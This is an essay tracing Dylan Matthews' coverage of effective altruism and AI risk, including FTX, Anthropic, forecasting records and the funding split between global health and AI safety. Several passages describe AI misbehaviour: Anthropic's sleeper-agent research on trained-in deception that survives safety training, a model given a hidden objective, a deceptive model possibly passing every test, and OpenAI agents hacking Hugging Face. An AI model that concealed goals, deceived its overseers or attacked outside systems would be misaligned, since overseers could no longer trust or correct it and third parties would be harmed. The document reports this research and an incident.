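Earths if every round succeeds: 2^10 = 1,024

Expected number of Earths: 1,024 ÷ 840 ≈ 1.22

A player who follows the formula will almost certainly end up destroying everything, in exchange for an expected gain of 22%. Matthews linked this to an account, unconfirmed at the time, of how Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, had explained to her staff the use of customers' money. Alameda could have accepted its losses and defaulted, but it took the money to try to save both companies, and both failed.

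In 2015 he had used the wizard who demands $10 to mock this kind of reasoning, and now he had a real case in which it seemed to have hurt a great many people. But Matthews wrote that longtermism was not the problem, because in practice longtermist funders mostly paid for work against specific threats, such as pandemics and AI, that could kill billions of people. People can want to prevent that without counting those not yet born. He still regarded Bostrom's writing on colonising the galaxy as close to science fiction, and thought philosophers had too much say over real decisions. His opinion of the astronomical numbers had hardly changed since 2015, but he no longer thought the case for reducing existential risk depended on them.

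Matthews also wanted charities to be more independent of their donors. Members of Bankman-Fried's network had sometimes pitched ideas to him by email and copied in Bankman-Fried, which is not how most foundations work. When Bankman-Fried fell, dozens of groups that had nothing to do with his crimes lost money and reputation. Matthews held up Open Philanthropy as a more professional model. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, agreed that the movement's culture needed to mature, but thought Matthews drew some importantly mistaken conclusions.

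### Inside Anthropic

In May 2023 Matthews visited Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, who had talked to him about AI at the 2015 conference, worked there, and Olah was a co-founder. All seven founders had come from OpenAI and said they wanted to build a company that put safety first. Vox published his profile of the company, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), that July.

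Anthropic's main argument for building powerful models was that safety researchers need them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physics professor, told Matthews that theorists left to themselves "have no clue what's going on". Kaufman had made a similar complaint in 2015, but by 2023 researchers could run experiments. Matthews watched Evan Hubinger plan a version of Claude that would seem helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then give it standard training, in which people rate a model's answers, to see whether the deception survived. Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume it would. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared, the team might just not have tried hard enough to create it. In January 2024 he and his colleagues reported that deceptive behavior they had trained into models could survive standard safety training.

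The company also hoped to influence other labs and governments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no lab wants to look less safe than its rivals, so a careful competitor could raise everyone's standards. Jack Clark, who ran its policy work, said politicians respond better to dangers they can see in an existing system than to hypothetical ones. Matthews asked whether this meant building "the super bomb" so that people would regulate it. Clark said he wanted to show governments that the technology could lead to a super bomb, so that they would regulate it before it did.

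David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Matthews that he disagreed with the whole approach. He said that a deceptive model might pass every test and that the leading companies should agree to stop. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Future Perfect fellow, worried that wanting to be known as a top lab would push Anthropic to release ever more capable models.

Anthropic could point to some restraint, since one of its engineers said it had built a model as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022 and held it back as unsafe to release. Its leaders also thought a company behind OpenAI could hardly be causing a race. Matthews disagreed, and compared the two companies to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Coca-Cola sells more, but it would charge higher prices and innovate more slowly if Pepsi didn't exist. The risk that safety work could backfire, which he had covered in a single sentence in 2015, was now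 central to a long article.

Anthropic's restraint in holding back its model is real evidence that its leaders meant what they said, but it gained little time. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after Anthropic had its own model ready, and Anthropic opened Claude 2 to the public in July 2023. Anthropic was also setting up a trust that would eventually choose three of the company's five directors, and the trust's members would own no shares in the company. But Anthropic had made no promise like the one in OpenAI's charter, which Amodei had championed while he worked there. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building human-level AI first.

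Matthews concluded that he would have started a private company too, given how slowly Congress moves and how little government laboratories pay. But he was uneasy, because investors might push a company to release a model before it was sure the model was safe. Clark himself told him it was "a real weird thing that this is not a government project".

The next month Matthews surveyed what the government might do. He covered four types of proposal, according to Best of AI's summary of *The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained* (2023): writing new rules for AI companies, setting up agencies or international bodies to enforce them, paying for research, and admitting more skilled immigrants. Some of the proposals aimed to stop AI systems from escaping human control, and others to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states, according to a passage reprinted by JL (2023)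 in *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*. In 2015 Matthews had struggled to think of any response to AI risk except more AI research.

### Reporting on his own movement

Matthews was open about belonging to the movement he covered. In a comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that he had considered writing the kind of book another member had proposed, but doubted outsiders would find it credible given his pledge, his donations to GiveWell and his many friends in the movement. In another comment he wrote, "I care a lot about persuading people of core EA ideas". Vox described Future Perfect as "inspired by" effective altruism but not part of it, and Matthews pointed out that his editor and most of the staff were not effective altruists.

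In August 2022, the month Matthews published his article on the movement's billions, Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. He disclosed the grant in that article but not the amount, which he gave after FTX collapsed. He also said then that the section kept full editorial control under the terms of all its grants and had put the project on hold. He wished they had never taken the money, since it "didn't actually help our reporting at all" and had put their reputation at risk, but he thought the decision had been reasonable given what they knew at the time.

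The August article is the best test of whether the grant affected his work, because Bankman-Fried was one of its main subjects. Matthews called the $10 million Bankman-Fried had spent on a failed congressional campaign in Oregon "a big optical blunder", and he worried about the movement's dependence on so few donors. He did not ask whether Bankman-Fried had made his fortune honestly, but neither did the professional investors who had put their own money into FTX, so there is little reason to think the grant explains the omission.

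His profile of Anthropic involved even more overlapping interests. McClave, whose foundation helped fund Future Perfect, had invested in the company, as had Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Matthews disclosed all three investments and both of the section's grants. He also noted that FTX valued its Anthropic stake at $500 million on its books, so the customers Bankman-Fried had cheated now had a reason to hope the company would succeed.

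## 2026: Matthews says he was wrong about AI

Matthews left Vox in late 2025, after nearly twelve years. *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025) reported in October that he was going to Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving the next month. Coefficient Giving lists him as an associate program officer in its Abundance and Growth Fund, which tries to speed up economic growth and innovation. Other teams there handle AI safety.

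He also went back to blogging for fun. In the blog's first post, *So It's Come to This*, Matthews wrote that it "emphatically does not speak for my employer". He gave a 60% chance that the blog would be mostly about the history of American welfare programs, the subject of a book project that had just collapsed. In April 2026 he wrote about AI instead, in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

The disclaimer matters because Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of AI safety. The essay praises Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until 2025. Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient's planning for very powerful AI arriving within a few years, commented on a draft. These ties are less troubling because Matthews had already used Vox to take back his dismissal of AI in August 2022,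 more than three years before he changed jobs. The essay adds an explanation of how he went wrong and expresses much more trust in the people he had doubted.

### What he thinks he got wrong

Matthews begins with three people he met at the 2015 conference. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Amanda Askell shaped Claude's personality. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood, which does technical safety research. All three had staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, which Matthews then thought was a bad bet.

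He remembers these three partly because they became important. Other attendees may have made the same bet and achieved little, and he admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. But this doesn't weaken his main point, which depends only on AI having become important.

Matthews admits a fairly narrow error. He had dismissed the idea that AI would improve quickly and could transform society, while the others were open to it. He doesn't think he should have adopted their estimates of the danger, since they disagreed with one another then and still do. Askell and Shlegeris weren't even working on AI safety full-time in 2015.

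Matthews blames his mistake on two habits of thought. First, he waited for mainstream institutions to react. If AI were such a big deal, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have little reason to try. Most computer scientists didn't foresee how far deep learning would scale, and COVID caught businesses badly unprepared.

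This habit was reasonable, since the silence of experts is usually good evidence, but it was slow. Hundreds of AI researchers did sign a joint warning about extinction in May 2023, nine months after Matthews had changed his mind. Anyone who had waited for that warning would have lost nearly eight years.

The other habit was a bias against anything that resembled "futurism", meaning arguments that required many leaps of imagination. He still thinks such speculation often fails, and cites the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists. But he concedes that it worked "shockingly well" in this case.

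Matthews still doubts some of what AI forecasters predict. Some of them expect the economy to grow by 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. He is extremely sceptical of this, and he doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert any time soon. But he wants to take the same attitude to startling predictions about AI that the writer Keith Gessen took to the historian Edward Keenan, who thought the collectivisation of Soviet farms mattered more than the Bolshevik Revolution. Gessen wrote that people could call Keenan crazy, but nobody would call him a fool.

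Matthews leaves much of his 2015 article unaddressed in the essay. He doesn't return to the wizard or to tiny probabilities, and he doesn't retract his concern for the poor. He recalls fearing that AI would distract a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. He explains why he was wrong about AI, but he doesn't say whether it did distract the movement.

### The forecasters' record

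Matthews now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more", and cites some of their recent forecasts as evidence. He says Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's predictions for 2025 were very accurate, except that both expected AI companies to earn much less than they did.

Both had entered a survey run by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers all 421 entrants, among whom Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth. The median entrant also did well on several tests of AI ability:

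| What entrants forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

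These are good forecasts for such a fast-moving field, and two people are unlikely to have placed that high among 421 by luck. But Matthews writes that Cotra and Wildeford were much closer than "the rest of us". The survey can't show that, because few of the entrants were outsiders. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half the entrants expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

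Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) contains some evidence about outsiders. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes that new models have reached benchmark scores much faster than most subject experts or "superforecasters" (people with an excellent forecasting record on general questions) predicted. He spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and was at first sceptical of his colleagues' AI work, so his history resembles Matthews's.

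The AI community has also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Matthews's other example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* struck many readers as wild when it appeared in June 2024. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews wrote in April that the world was on track for $650–700 billion, so even Aschenbrenner's projection was probably too low.

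Aschenbrenner did worse on revenue. He expected AI revenue to be running at $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and *How did Leopold do* (2026) puts the best figure at $60 billion as of March. Claude did most of the work on that assessment, which Matthews appears to have relied on, and Google's Gemini checked it.

The record is a good reason to listen when these people predict what AI will be able to do next year, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Someone can extend a trend in test scores accurately and still be wrong about what AI will do once it is far more capable than people.

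### Right about AI, but useful?

Matthews writes that taking AI seriously let Olah, Askell and Shlegeris do "incredibly impactful work". A large impact can be good or bad, however. Some readers accepted that the AI people had been right about progress but still asked what their work had improved. *Terminator* and *2001* had spread fear of intelligent machines decades earlier. Companies that sell AI want it to be reliable, so they might have paid for interpretability research anyway.

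Defenders pointed to government safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes that effective altruists had helped to build, often for modest pay. They argued that starting these even a few years early was worth something. They added that nobody could name an AI catastrophe that safety work had prevented, because AI had so far been too weak to cause one.

The field has grown. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students, whose first cohort had five fellows. It became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The critics were asking about the field's results, though, which these figures don't measure.

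In one experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. This is real progress, but interpretability wasn't responsible for all of it, since one of the successful teams searched the training data instead. The researchers had also planted the objective themselves, and one that arose by accident might be harder to find.

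A less artificial case came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told him that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an obvious interest in saying this, but he is probably right, since an AI company has little reason to pay for an investigator it doesn't control. But Redwood's work began after the hack, so it shows that safety researchers can help explain a failure, which is easier than preventing one.

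henryaj makes a harsher objection, that effective altruists built much of what they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training in which people rate a model's answers. They meant it as a safety technique, and it helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that millions of people wanted to use. People close to the movement also worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. These made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. By the journalist Karen Hao's account, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in OpenAI's new supercomputer for one language model, while many of his colleagues doubted that it would work.

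henryaj compares them unfavourably with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept his findings quiet and urged other physicists to do the same. He pressed the US government to build the bomb only when he thought Germany was trying to.

As henryaj admits, it is hard to say how much difference these people made. RLHF was probably not essential, because companies can also make a usable assistant by training a model on examples of good answers. Researchers at Baidu had published similar scaling results in 2017. The strongest part of the case is Amodei's push to spend so much so early, since a company that waits for proof moves more slowly. Even if he brought powerful AI forward by only a year or two, safety researchers lost that time. One reply is that none of this counts against safety work now, because nobody can undo the acceleration.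 That is a fair argument about where to give next, but it doesn't show that the earlier work did more good than harm. Matthews had raised this worry in 2015 and again in 2022, but his 2026 essay doesn't mention it.

### Money for poverty and money for AI

In the year Matthews warned that AI was displacing poverty, donors gave about 90 times as much to GiveWell's charities as Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. Its only sizeable AI grant was the $1,186,000 recorded in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015). Since then the gap has closed:

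| Year | GiveWell, global health | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $110 million | $1.2 million | 1% |
| 2024 | $397 million | $168 million | 30% |
| 2025 | $418 million | $351 million | 46% |
| 2026 (expected) | about $1 billion | over $1 billion | about half |

The recent AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the forecast for global health from GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The comparison is rough because Coefficient supplies part of GiveWell's money and also funds global health directly, and because other donors fund AI safety too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, put about 86% of its 2025 grants into AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The recent figures also include money that funders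 have promised to pay out over several years.

The share of this money that goes to fighting poverty has halved since 2015, but the amount has nearly quadrupled, or almost tripled after inflation. The amount is the better measure for a donor who cares about how many children sleep under bed nets, and by that measure Matthews's fear has not come true.

But AI could still have crowded out other giving, because the total might otherwise have risen faster. Between 2024 and 2025, GiveWell's grants grew by 5% and Coefficient's AI safety grants by 109%. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* at first concluded that AI and other longtermist causes were squeezing global health funding, but withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied missing figures. The fuller data showed GiveWell's funding holding steady but growing more slowly than the movement's total. Berger also acknowledges in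 his letter that Coefficient still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions".

It is possible to estimate what was at stake in those decisions. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life through a good health charity, an assumed round number, and that Coefficient had spent all its 2025 AI safety money that way:

$351 million ÷ $5,000 ≈ 70,000 lives

70,000 ÷ 8 billion people ≈ 1 in 114,000

The AI grants did more good than this, counting only people alive today, if they cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 114,000. Many people who take AI risk seriously would find that easy to believe, but nobody can measure it. On this point, Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers is as valid as it was in 2015, and about a hundred times as much money is at stake as when the whole field spent $3.3 million.

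The jump in global health funding in 2026 depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its commitment to GiveWell for the year to $1 billion, from the $175 million it had promised in December 2025. Coefficient calls this a "one-off surge". With more money coming in, GiveWell lowered its funding threshold for programs from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six. It has also put about $50 million this year into gaps left by cuts to foreign aid, which threaten the world's poorest people far more directly than any donor's interest in AI does.

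Coefficient gave more partly because it expects a wave of new donations, much of it from people who got rich from AI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and several have long-standing ties to effective altruism. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and a tenth of the spending went to global health, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, more than three times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. The movement's early interest in AI could then lead to far more bed nets than it displaced.

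Anthropic did go public in November, but most of this money has only been pledged. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient, because the donors are a collection of individuals. They may well prefer to fund AI safety. After FTX, effective altruists also have good reason not to rely on one young company's wealth.

### Priorities and careers

Members' opinions have shifted along with the money. Global poverty was clearly the top cause in the movement's 2015 survey. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that AI risk had caught up by 2024, with about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents rating each cause a top or near-top priority. Support for animal welfare had also grown.

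Despite the tie, more and less committed members disagreed. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 30% and 46%. The most committed members are presumably the most likely to run organisations and conferences, so someone who judged the movement by its events, as Matthews did in 2015, might think it cared more about AI than its members do on average.

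80,000 Hours, which once advised young people to earn money to give to charity, announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make advanced AI go well. This is a clearer case of displacement than the donation figures, because a person can split donations between two causes but can't work full-time on both. Some of the people it now steers towards AI would otherwise have worked on global health, but others would never have joined the movement, and AI safety increasingly recruits through its own programmes.

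### A political target

Effective altruism's association with AI has also made it a target for the Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

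Other critics think the movement is too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also argued that it was too open to handing the future to AI. Trump's officials and Williams want opposite things, but both can point to the same people to support their criticism, because effective altruists have warned about AI and also helped to build it. Even Berger, whose organisation funds much of the movement, told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage".

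Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who works on AI policy, thinks people mistake a loud minority for the whole movement. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she argues that most AI safety researchers she knows work on narrow problems such as cybersecurity and export controls, and that few think AI will probably kill everyone. She also lists what the movement has done for the poor, including about 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates it has helped save. Olvera had been bewildered by how little people cared about the global poor, and the movement's ideas felt like a missing piece. Months after reading a book on effective altruism, she booked a flight from a posting in West Africa to the movement's 2017 conference in California. She writes that many members like her have kept quiet during the attacks on the movement.
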